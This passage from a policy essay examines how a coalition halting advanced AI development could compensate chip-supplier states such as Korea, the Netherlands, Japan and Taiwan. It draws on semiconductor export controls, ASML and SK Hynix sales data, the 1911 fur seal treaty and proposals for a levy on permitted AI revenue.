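The Multilateral Fund paid poorer countries to give up a minor product. Chip export controls are a closer precedent for a halt, because the United States asked the Netherlands, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to give up sales to China of some of their most valuable technology for a shared security aim. A halt would need China as a member, but almost the same governments and companies would lose money.

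### From American rules to an allied understanding

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make advanced processors and memory. It had consulted its allies but acted alone. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying machines as fast as they could before restrictions arrived, and because American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs the United States refused to bear itself.

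The American rules were risky. They covered 11 types of machine for which China had no foreign substitute, but Dutch and Japanese companies could have developed substitutes once their American rivals had left the Chinese market. CSIS estimates that these substitutes could have let China's chip industry recover within a year or two, instead of decades. American companies would then have lost their sales with almost no benefit to the United States.

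In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US export controls, though some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding". They would not sell China the types of machine that American companies had stopped selling there, and they would restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines. All three governments kept the terms secret, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. CSIS describes no cash payment to either ally, but the secret terms could include unannounced benefits.

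The benefits that became public required very little from Washington. Each country's promise to restrict exports protected the others' companies from losing customers to a competitor. In December 2022 the United States also blacklisted SMEE, the Chinese company trying to build its own lithography machines, and CSIS thinks this probably helped persuade the Dutch and Japanese. Two years later, when Washington extended its rules to more foreign-made machines, it exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands because both had their own controls, but it did not exempt shipments from Korea.

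The Dutch also regained some control over their own export licences. From September 2024, ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to ship two older models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The change brought those machines under Dutch restrictions, so it did more for Dutch sovereignty than for ASML's revenue.

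Japan's rules under the agreement took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, which gave Chinese customers most of a year after the American announcement to stock up. ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of its more advanced machines. A halt coalition that took a year to bring its rules into force could expect a similar rush to buy AI chips.

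### What ASML forecast and what it sold

In January 2024, ASML forecast that the export controls would reduce its Chinese sales that year by 10 to 15 percent, according to TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024). That would be a loss of about €640 million to €950 million, based on its 2023 machine sales to China. Those sales instead rose by about €2.6 billion in 2024.

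| Year | ASML's machine sales worldwide | China's share | Machine sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €15.4 billion | About 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | €21.9 billion | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | €24.5 billion | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | About €32 billion | About 20% | €6.4 billion |

The 2023 and 2024 shares come from ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025), and the 2025 share comes from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. The last row assumes that servicing keeps its recent share of revenue and that China will account for 20 percent of machine sales, as the finance chief stated in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). Other reports apply the 20 percent to total sales, which would make €8.9 billion including servicing.

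ASML's next forecast was also too low. In July 2025 the company expected China to provide about 25 percent of that year's revenue, but the share was 33 percent, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). Japanese companies' sales in China also stayed high. Tokyo Electron earned nearly half its revenue there in the spring of 2024, after the controls had supposedly cut it off from some of its best Chinese customers.

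A coalition that paid ASML according to its forecast would have compensated it for lost sales in what turned out to be its best year in China. The controls may still have reduced ASML's revenue. Sales rose because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines for fear of further restrictions, and the controls covered only the better models. Nobody can observe the sales that the controls prevented, but if ASML's Chinese sales in 2024 were 10 to 15 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, it lost between €1.0 billion and €1.6 billion in that record year.

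ASML has also never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019. Comparing sales before and after 2022 misses this loss. The loss may not have been large, because ASML had a queue of other customers. In an AI halt, those customers might all stop buying at once. The export controls are therefore much better evidence of how allied governments bargain than of how much their companies would lose.

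### Korea's factories in China

Korean chipmakers had a harder problem than ASML because they had factories in China. In 2023 SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi made about half of the company's DRAM and roughly 15 percent of the world's, according to South China Morning Post's *Chip maker SK Hynix to complete plant construction*. SK Hynix had also agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's plant in Dalian, in a $9 billion deal. The Dalian plant makes NAND, the memory that stores data when the power is off. Both plants need American machines, so Washington could slowly make them obsolete by refusing licences.

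The United States gave Korean companies money in return for building chip plants on American soil. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the government awarded up to $4.75 billion to Samsung and $458 million to SK Hynix. Recipients also had to limit their expansion in China for ten years, to 5 percent of capacity for advanced chips and 10 percent for older ones, or risk having to repay the grant. SK Hynix's award was less than its average daily operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, although its profits were much smaller when it accepted the terms.

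Equipment licences mattered more than subsidies. In October 2022, Korean and Taiwanese companies with plants in China received one-year permissions to import American machines. A year later the Commerce Department let SK Hynix import them indefinitely. The department revoked that permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with yearly licences that limit quantities and exclude upgrades and expansion, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). The indefinite permission lasted little more than two years, much less than a chip factory's working life.

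In November 2026 Reuters reported that SK Hynix wanted to install American machines in an empty clean room at Dalian and use the income to help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, still refused to allow more machines for upgrades or expansion, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). His department had not formally rejected the application, and the two sides were also negotiating a separate licence to maintain the plant in 2027.

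SK hynix argues that it isn't expanding its Dalian plant, because it finished the clean room in 2023. It would also need a waiver from the US Treasury, which is waiting to see what the Commerce Department does. 이 reports in *美, 다롄 공장 장비 허가 보류…"SK하이닉스 정상 반입 중* that machines the US has already licensed are still arriving at Dalian.

Seoul complains that Washington wants Korean companies to invest in America while limiting the Chinese business that could help pay for it. A senior official of Korea's ruling party told Korea JoongAng Daily (*U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*) that the United States still believes governments can steer decisions that belong to companies. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that American policy risks imposing heavy commercial burdens on the companies whose help the United States needs. China's state newspaper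 *Global Times* has used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. These are the views of officials and commentators, and ordinary Koreans may care much less about Korean chipmakers' business in China.

Washington has sometimes asked Korea to forgo new sales as well as give up existing ones. In 2023, when Beijing was considering a ban on products from the American memory maker Micron, the United States asked Seoul to stop Korean companies from taking Micron's customers, the *Financial Times* reported. A halt would require similar restraint from every supplier whose competitor had stopped selling.

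### Washington's case

American officials can reply that their own companies lost Chinese sales first and lost more kinds of business. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers cannot service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Servicing those machines helps China make chips that its armed forces might use. On this view, the allies have shared the security benefit of the controls without bearing a full share of the cost.

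Washington also has a good argument about Dalian. The Commerce Department called the old permissions a loophole left by the Biden administration, according to 김 in *로이터 "SK하이닉스 450억 달러 뉴욕 투자, 美 대중규제 복병"*. In August 2025 the department said publicly that it did not intend to license upgrades or extra capacity at plants in China, so SK Hynix knew the policy before it offered to build in New York. Lianhe Zaobao's *路透：美国对华出口限制令SK海力士纽约建厂计划受阻* reports that the company wants to make more advanced NAND at Dalian, which is hard to distinguish from an upgrade. The company also does not strictly need the money, since it has about $75 billion in net cash.

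I find Washington's case more persuasive on this licence than on its treatment of Korea in general. A government that changes the rules for a factory twice in three years gives its allies reason to doubt its next promise, even if each change was defensible.

Some members of Congress want to set allies a deadline rather than persuade them. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the best type ASML may still sell there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. After that, Washington would apply its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. By autumn, senators had proposed adding the bill to the annual defence act.

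The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is about 18 percent of its expected 2026 revenue. The reported terms include a penalty for refusing but no payment for agreeing. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has brought up the bill several times with President Trump and members of Congress, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*. ASML's finance chief argues that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML has an interest in making that argument, though the argument may still be correct.

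This threat is more credible than the tariff on Korea discussed earlier, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Washington could block them at little cost to American buyers. A halt coalition could use the same power against a supplier that refused to join. China's membership would also remove one of the allies' main worries. Park (2026) recalls in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Japanese politicians and executives feared in 2023 that following Washington would provoke Beijing. If both powers wanted a supplier to stop, it could obey one without fearing the other, though it would also have nobody to play off against the coalition.

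Park recommends that the United States acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls. So far, the United States has relied mostly on exemptions, subsidies for American factories and threats. Allies still joined, which is mildly encouraging for a coalition with little cash. But their companies' sales were booming, and allies might ask for more if those companies were closing production lines.

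### Payments in kind

A coalition could compensate suppliers with something other than money. The options differ in what they cost, whom they help and how long a supplier can rely on them.

| Payment in kind | Cost to the giver | Who gains most | How easily the giver can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff relief | Lost customs revenue and more foreign competition | Korea and Taiwan | Very easily, often by presidential order |
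| Guaranteed orders for permitted AI | Payments for chips that buyers may not need | Memory makers and foundries | With difficulty once there is a contract |
| Security commitments | Military spending and a greater risk of being drawn into a war | Taiwan, Korea and Japan | A promise easily, delivered weapons hardly at all |
| Access to computing | Very little if chips are idle | Countries with few chips | Easily, by cancelling licences or accounts |
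| Membership of a group such as Pax Silica | Officials' time and some shared projects | Countries seeking investment and influence | Fairly easily |

#### Tariff relief

Taiwan's 2026 trade deal with the United States is the most developed example. A Taiwanese company that builds an American factory may export up to 2.5 times the new capacity free of tariffs during construction and 1.5 times afterwards, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could send up to 250,000 wafers' worth of chips tariff-free during construction and 150,000 after that.

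This formula would not suit a halt, because it rewards companies for adding capacity when the coalition may want less of it. It also suits memory makers badly, because Samsung and SK Hynix keep costs down by concentrating production in very large clusters in Korea, while TSMC benefits from being near its American customers. A halt coalition could instead base the tariff-free quota on a supplier's inspection record.

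Tariff relief on chips also shrinks as the supplier's losses grow. Suppose a supplier sells chips worth 100 a year to the United States under a 25 percent tariff, and bears half of the tariff while its customers pay the rest through higher prices. Relief is worth 12.5 a year to the supplier. If a halt cuts those sales to 60, the relief is worth 7.5, even though the supplier has lost 40 in sales.

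Tariff relief on goods other than chips would hold its value better. Korea sold the United States $26.2 billion of goods in November 2026. If half of these were not chips and faced a 15 percent tariff, removing the tariff would save at most $24 billion a year, while the fall in memory prices in the Bank of Korea's harsher scenario would cost Korea more than $300 billion a year. Most of the savings would go to carmakers and other exporters, so Seoul would have to tax them to help its chipmakers.

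Suppliers may also doubt that tariff relief is a payment. Washington is preparing a second round of chip tariffs, and an exemption would leave Korea no better off than it was before Washington threatened them. In the terms used earlier, the coalition would be agreeing not to apply a penalty.

#### Guaranteed orders

The coalition could promise to buy chips for permitted AI, such as medical systems or existing chatbots. In a partial precedent, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to raise the price that manufacturers received for pneumococcal vaccines sold to poor countries, so that companies would build enough factories. The buyers needed those vaccines, whereas a halt coalition might buy memory chips mainly to keep a supplier in business.

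A price guarantee would address Korea's main risk more directly. The standard memory chip mentioned earlier cost $51 in November. If a halt halved that price and the coalition guaranteed $40, it would owe the supplier $14.50 per chip, or $14.5 billion for a billion chips. The supplier would keep producing, and its engineers would keep their skills. But customers would pay only the market price, so the memory would go to whoever could use it.

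The coalition should guarantee orders for ordinary memory chips rather than AI processors, because a government that collected surplus processors could use them for training if the halt broke down. Guaranteed orders would help ASML much less, since it depends on chipmakers expanding, so the Dutch government would want a separate guarantee for servicing and replacement machines.

#### Security commitments

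Korea already discusses security and technology with Washington at the same time. A collection of articles from the Korea Economic Institute (2026) covers nuclear submarines and the defence industry alongside civil nuclear power and AI export controls. Help with submarines could be worth a great deal to a Korean government without requiring American taxpayers to pay SK Hynix's shareholders, but it would not replace lost wages or tax revenue.

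Security is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer Taiwan, because a halt might weaken Taiwan's silicon shield. It is also the hardest thing to include in a treaty with China. The Netherlands already has NATO's guarantee, so another promise would add little. The United States would have to word any security offer carefully, because an ally that heard protection described as compensation for a halt might conclude that it would lose that protection by refusing.

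#### Access to computing

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used access to chips as an inducement. It gave close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, almost unrestricted access and set limits for most other countries. In May 2025, four months later and before the main requirements had taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A supplier that had closed a production line in return for preferential access would then have lost that advantage.

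Another risk of rationing access, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns, is that countries in the second tier might slowly drift away from American control by building their own technology or adopting open models, which anyone can download. In a halt, giving access would cost little, largely because many chips would be idle, but for the same reason a country could rent computing cheaply without special privilege.

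#### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect allied supply chains for AI, with Korea among its founding members. In November 2026 ten countries, including the United States, Korea, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed its San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer. They also plan working groups, including one to create hubs that attract AI investment. The Netherlands was expected to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*.

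Pax Silica would be a convenient place to discuss compensation because several important suppliers already meet there, but neither Taiwan nor China has signed its declaration. The members also joined to build more AI, so a halt would remove part of what attracted them. A person familiar with the declaration told a newspaper that it doesn't single out China, though many observers see the group as a bloc against China.

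Korea's experience suggests that membership alone brings few benefits. Korea was a founder of Pax Silica and sent a vice foreign minister to the group's second summit in June, but the Commerce Department was still withholding the Dalian licence in November. A halt treaty would have to state the benefits of membership precisely. For example, it could set a deadline for licence decisions, with automatic approval for any application that officials had not rejected by then.

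### Why demands for investment run the other way

A side payment should make a supplier better off, but the investment that the United States demands would move suppliers' money, jobs and skills there, which could leave them worse off. Seoul and Washington are discussing a $200 billion package, about 9 percent of Korea's GDP. Korean officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington was also pressing chipmakers to invest more outside that package.

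If SK Hynix builds a plant in New York, it owns the plant and keeps the profits. But the plant may earn less than one in Korea, where suppliers are nearby and labour is cheaper. Korea also loses the construction jobs and some of the tax revenue. The pressure to invest in the United States increased around the time the Korean government began serious work on a new chip cluster in Honam, in the country's southwest. Some Koreans worry about their "industrial sovereignty".

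These demands raise the payment a supplier needs to join a halt. The supplier in the first bargaining example needed 40, and would need 60 if it also had to build a foreign plant that would earn 20 less than it cost. The two demands also make each other more expensive to meet, because a halt reduces demand for memory while new factories increase supply. A Korean company could build a plant at Washington's request and then lose money on it because of a treaty Washington also requested.

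American officials have a reason to want the plants anyway, because plants in Texas or New York would keep running if China invaded Taiwan or blockaded the region. They would also make Korea and Taiwan less indispensable, which would reduce their power to delay a halt. Both governments may therefore want their compensation settled before the plants are finished.

Dropping some of the demands would compensate Korea without money from Congress. Suppose Washington released Korea from $40 billion of the $200 billion package, and Korea had expected to lose 30 cents on each dollar. The concession would be worth $12 billion to Korea. The United States would lose some factories and the jobs in them, and the president would have to explain the loss to the towns that had expected them.

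## Sharing revenue from the AI that remains permitted

Companies could still earn a large income during a halt by selling access to the models it permits. The coalition could give supplier states a share of that income, so that they would not depend on new appropriations each year. Four governments made a similar bargain over North Pacific fur seals in 1911, and it lasted thirty years.

### The fur seal treaty of 1911

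Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore in summer to breed, most of them on the Pribilof Islands in Alaska. Hunters on land can pick out young males, which the herd can spare, but hunters at sea shot or speared whatever they found and lost many of the animals they hit. Females made up 60 to 80 percent of the catch at sea, according to Baker, Wilke and Baltzo (1970), in *The Northern Fur Seal*. A 1912 census put the Pribilof herd at only about 216,000, although scientists now think that count was too low.

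The United States, Russia and Japan owned islands where fur seals bred. Canada, for which Britain negotiated, owned none, but its ships hunted seals at sea, as Japan's did. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* banned hunting at sea and compensated Canada and Japan in skins. The United States and Russia each had to give 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15 percent to Japan. Japan gave 10 percent of its own, much smaller harvest to each of the other three. These shares were percentages of value as well as number, so an owner could not hand over only its worst skins.

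The United States insisted on its right to stop the killing altogether, which would have left Canada and Japan with no skins to share. The treaty therefore guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 American skins per year. If the Americans took 5,000 skins, for example, each country would receive 1,000 instead of the 750 due under a 15 percent share. If the Americans took none, they owed each country $10,000 for the year, which they could recover later, with 4 percent interest, by keeping some of the skins due to that country. They owed nothing if the herd fell below 100,000. The guarantee soon mattered, because in 1912 Congress suspended commercial killing on the islands for five years.

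The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect. Britain had wanted compensation for the Canadian hunters' lost business. Washington refused, according to *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, because the business was no longer profitable and would eventually have wiped out the seals it depended on. The $200,000 was instead an advance on future skins, and the four governments' official statement called it "in effect merely a loan". The argument that the business was no longer profitable would not apply to SK Hynix, which is making money.

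The negotiations also show how hard it is to bring in the last necessary member. In 1897 the United States, Russia and Japan agreed to a one-year ban on condition that Britain joined, but Britain declined and the agreement lapsed. Japanese ships began hunting the American herd in 1901, free of the restrictions that bound the Canadians, and soon 30 to 50 ships did so each year. A deal with Britain alone had become useless, so Japan could expect the same terms as Britain, and it got them even though it also had islands of its own to protect.

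The treaty combined payment with enforcement. Its members closed their ports to ships that hunted seals at sea and banned imports of skins without an official mark. Any member's navy could seize an offending ship on the high seas, but only the ship's own country could try the crew.

The Pribilof seal herd did well under the bargain. Baker and colleagues report that it had grown to well over a million by 1970. Roppel (1984) reports in *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981* that the islands yielded an average of 71,500 males a year between 1940 and 1956. A 15 percent share of that is about 10,700 skins, more than ten times the guaranteed minimum.

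This growth is the main reason to be careful with the comparison. Stopping the hunt at sea increased the harvest on land, so the owners could give away 30 percent of it and still gain. A halt would not enlarge the permitted AI business in the same way.

A halt would save AI companies much of what they spend on training. Computing for training, research and internal use cost Anthropic an estimated $5.9 billion or more in the first half of 2026. A company that no longer had to train a successor to each model could keep more of what the model earned. A coalition could reasonably ask for part of that saving, since it would largely be revenue that chip and cloud suppliers had lost. But non-cancellable contracts would delay the saving, and some of the money for training came from investors, who might not provide it for anything else.

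### How the sharing ended

In October 1940 Japan gave the twelve months' notice that the treaty required. Grew (1940), the American ambassador in Tokyo, sent Washington a translation of Japan's terms for a new agreement. Japan wanted to hunt seals at sea again, stop distributing skins among the members, and hold the seal population at 850,000.

Relations between the two countries were already very bad. In a telegram the following June, Grew suggested that Japan might be retaliating for the American decision to end a commercial treaty, or might expect large profits from a herd that had been off limits for decades. He added that Japan had for many years given the same reasons for revising the treaty. He doubted the profits would be large, because American import rules would probably keep out skins taken at sea.

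The United States and Canada carried on without Japan, and Canada's share of the Pribilof skins rose to 20 percent. In 1957 all four countries, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place, signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, a similar treaty that restored the 15 percent shares for Canada and Japan. It again banned commercial hunting at sea but required members to study whether they could safely allow some.

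The recipients' income still depended on how the owner managed the herd. Between 1956 and 1968 the United States removed more than 300,000 females that its managers considered surplus. They expected that if fewer pups were born, a larger share would survive, enough to support a steady harvest of 55,000 to 60,000 males a year. But Roppel reports that the harvest fell to an average of 27,347 between 1972 and 1981, so a 15 percent share came to about 4,100 skins. He lists several possible causes of the decline, including lost food and discarded fishing nets, but none is proven. A supplier state that took a share of AI revenue would face the same risk from decisions made by OpenAI or the American government.

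The second treaty expired in October 1984. All four governments had signed an extension two days earlier, and Japan, Canada and the Soviet Union ratified it. The US Senate held a hearing but never took final action, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *North Pacific Fur Seal; Pribilof Island Population; Designation as Depleted* (1988). Without the treaty, American law no longer allowed a commercial harvest, so the sharing stopped. By then the herd had shrunk to less than half its mid-century size, and animal welfare groups were campaigning against the harvest. Canada and Japan had complied with the treaty but lost their income because the legislature of the country that owned the herd did not approve the extension.

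### Benefit sharing in proposals for AI

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI are meant to ensure that poorer countries gain from a technology that a few rich companies control, rather than to compensate countries for lost revenue.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations, the same limit that Scher and colleagues later chose for training. Article VII would commit members to collaborate in good faith so that the potential benefits of safe AI are "distributed globally". The article is a single sentence that doesn't specify a payer, amount or formula, or mention the states that make chips.

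*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international laboratory train advanced AI while its members ban such training everywhere else. Members would jointly support the laboratory and share what it produced. Hausenloy et al. expect scientific results first, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If the laboratory later built safe general systems, members would also share the profits. Members would have to restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. As a member, the Netherlands would share the benefits but receive nothing extra for the machines ASML could no longer sell. The proposal cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent but does not discuss its Multilateral Fund.

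MIRI's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, includes the open question of how countries could share AI's benefits during a moratorium. Claire Dennis, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, and several colleagues covered the subject in more detail that year in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They distinguish between sharing resources such as computing power, widening access to AI systems, and transferring some of the financial proceeds. Leading AI states and companies would provide these benefits, mainly to low- and middle-income countries. One motive they discuss is encouraging states to join agreements on AI, which is also the purpose of a side payment. But Korea and Taiwan differ from the main recipients because they are neither poor nor short of computing hardware.

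Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that controllable "tool AI" could provide most of what people want from AI without the danger of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. People would benefit mostly by using the tools, so no state would pay another. Aguirre suggests a training limit of 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher than in the two draft treaties. That limit would leave a much larger industry to buy suppliers' chips and pay taxes.

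The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the most precise of these ideas about money. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the good of humanity. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

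World output is about $120 trillion, so the first threshold is a profit of about $120 billion a year. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 and would owe nothing. SK Hynix is earning operating profit at a rate of about $250 billion a year, and would owe about $1.3 billion if the clause applied to chipmakers and counted operating profit. The clause is meant to spread the gains from AI, but at 2026 profits it would take money from a supplier that a halt coalition wanted to compensate.

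A broader moral argument leads to a similar difficulty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. They base this partly on human rights and the luck of where a person is born, and note that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. They acknowledge that the argument from human rights loses its force once basic needs are met. By that standard, a Korean shareholder has a very weak claim, and money from permitted AI should go to poorer people first. The case for paying Korea rests instead on the value of its cooperation to the coalition.

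| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | Not specified | The world | Not mentioned as recipients |
| MAGIC | Member states | Member states | Only as ordinary members |
| MIRI's research agenda | Open question | Open question | No scheme |
| Dennis and colleagues | Leading AI states and companies | Mainly poorer countries | Not the intended recipients |
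| Aguirre's tool AI | Nobody, beyond ordinary purchases | Users | Only through chip sales |
| Windfall clause | Companies with enormous profits | Humanity as a whole | No special share |
| Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | No detailed scheme | Everyone | No special claim |

None of these proposals is designed to compensate chip suppliers. A coalition could still borrow ideas from them, but it would have to work out for itself how much to pay.

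### A levy on permitted AI

The simplest way to share revenue from permitted AI is to charge companies a percentage of it. A levy on profit would raise little at first, because some of the largest developers lose money. Profit is also easier to hide than revenue, because companies can move costs between subsidiaries.

A plain revenue levy can charge for the same service twice. Suppose a developer sells access to a model for 100 to a software company, which builds it into a product and sells that for 150. A 10 percent levy on both sales collects 25. If the software company could deduct what it paid the developer, as businesses do under a value-added tax, the levy would collect 10 from the developer and 5 from the software company. The total of 15 is 10 percent of the final price. Charging only the developer would be simpler.

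Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Reports in September put OpenAI's between about $50 billion and nearly $70 billion. Axios attributed the higher figure to unnamed sources. Together, the two companies were taking in roughly $115 billion to $135 billion a year. These figures project about a month of recent revenue over a full year, so they assume that customers keep spending.

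A 10 percent levy on that revenue would raise $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion a year. SK Hynix made an operating profit of about $63 billion in the third quarter, so a year of the levy would equal 17 to 20 days of that profit. SK Hynix's loss was estimated earlier at $88 billion a year, measured against its average 2026 profit. Covering that loss would take a levy of 65 to 77 percent, which would put most developers out of business. A 10 percent levy would cover it only if the two companies' revenue reached $880 billion a year.

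Including Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers would raise more, but their accounts mix AI with search, advertising and office software. The coalition could avoid this problem by charging for chips instead, since inspectors would already be counting them in monitored data centres. A yearly fee of $1,000 on each of 20 million chips, for example, would raise $20 billion a year. The fee would be about 3 percent of the mid-2025 price of an H100. It would also fall on the many chips used to select advertisements and social media posts, and it would encourage owners to retire old chips early, which might increase Nvidia's sales if the owners replaced them.

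Either the developer's government or the customer's could collect the levy. Collection by the developer's government is easier because there are few developers, but it would make the US Treasury responsible for almost all the money. Collection by the customer's government resembles the way European countries already collect value-added tax on digital services from foreign sellers, and it would spread the work and the political responsibility more widely.

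The coalition would also need a rule for dividing the proceeds. The 1911 treaty gave Canada and Japan equal percentages of the American and Russian skins, regardless of how much each had hunted. The table compares equal shares of a $12.5 billion levy with shares proportional to loss. The Korean figure is the $88 billion for SK Hynix, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Supplier | Loss per year | In proportion to loss | Equal shares |
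|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | $88 billion | $8.3 billion (9% of loss) | $3.1 billion (4%) |
| Taiwan | $30 billion | $2.8 billion (9%) | $3.1 billion (10%) |
| Netherlands | $10 billion | $0.9 billion (9%) | $3.1 billion (31%) |
| Japan | $5 billion | $0.5 billion (9%) | $3.1 billion (63%) |

Equal shares make the levy worth having for the Netherlands and Japan but almost irrelevant to Korea. They could suit a coalition that had already satisfied Korea in another way, such as guaranteed memory orders. Proportional shares are easier to defend, but they give no government enough to change its mind.

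The levy could also reduce chip sales slightly. Suppose a developer raises its prices by 11 percent to recover a 10 percent levy, and customers respond by using 10 percent less, so they still spend 100. The levy collects 10. If the developer's costs resemble Anthropic's, its spending on computing to serve those customers falls from about 15 to 13.5. The suppliers as a group lose at most 1.5 in sales and gain 10 from the levy.

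### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The United States has already tried to take a percentage of revenue from AI hardware. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, two chips with reduced performance, if the companies gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated a lower rate.

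Lawyers quickly raised two objections. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge for that reason. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging fees for considering export licence applications. The administration's best defence was that the companies had agreed to pay. Companies that wanted licences had little reason to sue, so the deal could survive without a court approving it. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

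The deal produced very little money at first. Nvidia had said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025 if political obstacles cleared, which would have given the US government $300 million to $750 million at its 15 percent share. But the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million, 15 percent of which would be about $7.5 million.

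In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The following month his government imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the government could require those bound for China to enter the United States first and tax them as imports. The tariff gave the payment a firmer legal basis than a private promise, though critics still called it an export tax.

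Congress could more easily avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes with a levy on permitted AI, because it can tax American companies' domestic revenue. It is less clear whether Congress could tax their sales to foreign customers, because the ban covers exported "articles" and access to a chatbot may or may not be one.

The arrangement also gave the whole share to the US Treasury, even though the chips contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. A coalition that wanted to compensate suppliers during a halt would have to persuade Washington to give up a kind of revenue it had recently begun to collect.

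### If the revenue shrinks

A revenue share pays least when AI sales are weak, which is also when suppliers are likely to lose most. If a halt discouraged customers and halved the two developers' revenue, a 10 percent levy would raise only about $6 billion.

The levy's revenue depends even more on how strict the halt is. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets companies keep running existing models. Miotti's draft bans developing, using or possessing systems above the limit. Dozens of models already exceed that limit, and the most popular products of 2026 depend on ones far above it. Under that treaty, most of the revenue the levy was supposed to tax would become illegal on the first day. Members would also be expected to lower the limit as developers learn to build powerful systems with less computing, which could shrink the tax base further each year.

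A minimum payment like the one in the fur seal treaty could partly solve this problem. The coalition could promise suppliers a fixed amount each year and use the levy to pay as much of it as possible. Members would have to pay the rest from their budgets, which would bring back the annual votes that the levy was meant to avoid. If the promise were $20 billion and the levy raised $6 billion, they would owe $14 billion.

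An advance would bring the money forward but would not increase it. Suppose Korea received $50 billion at the start and repaid it at 4 percent interest from its $8.3 billion annual share. Repayment would take about seven years, during which Korea would receive nothing more from the levy. An advance could help retrain workers or finish half-built factories, but it would not replace seven years of lost exports.

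Revenue could also grow if lower prices and new uses for existing models brought in more customers. A fixed percentage would then give suppliers a growing income. They would probably value that share more if they expected the halt to restrict training tightly but allow most other AI activity.

### One country's companies

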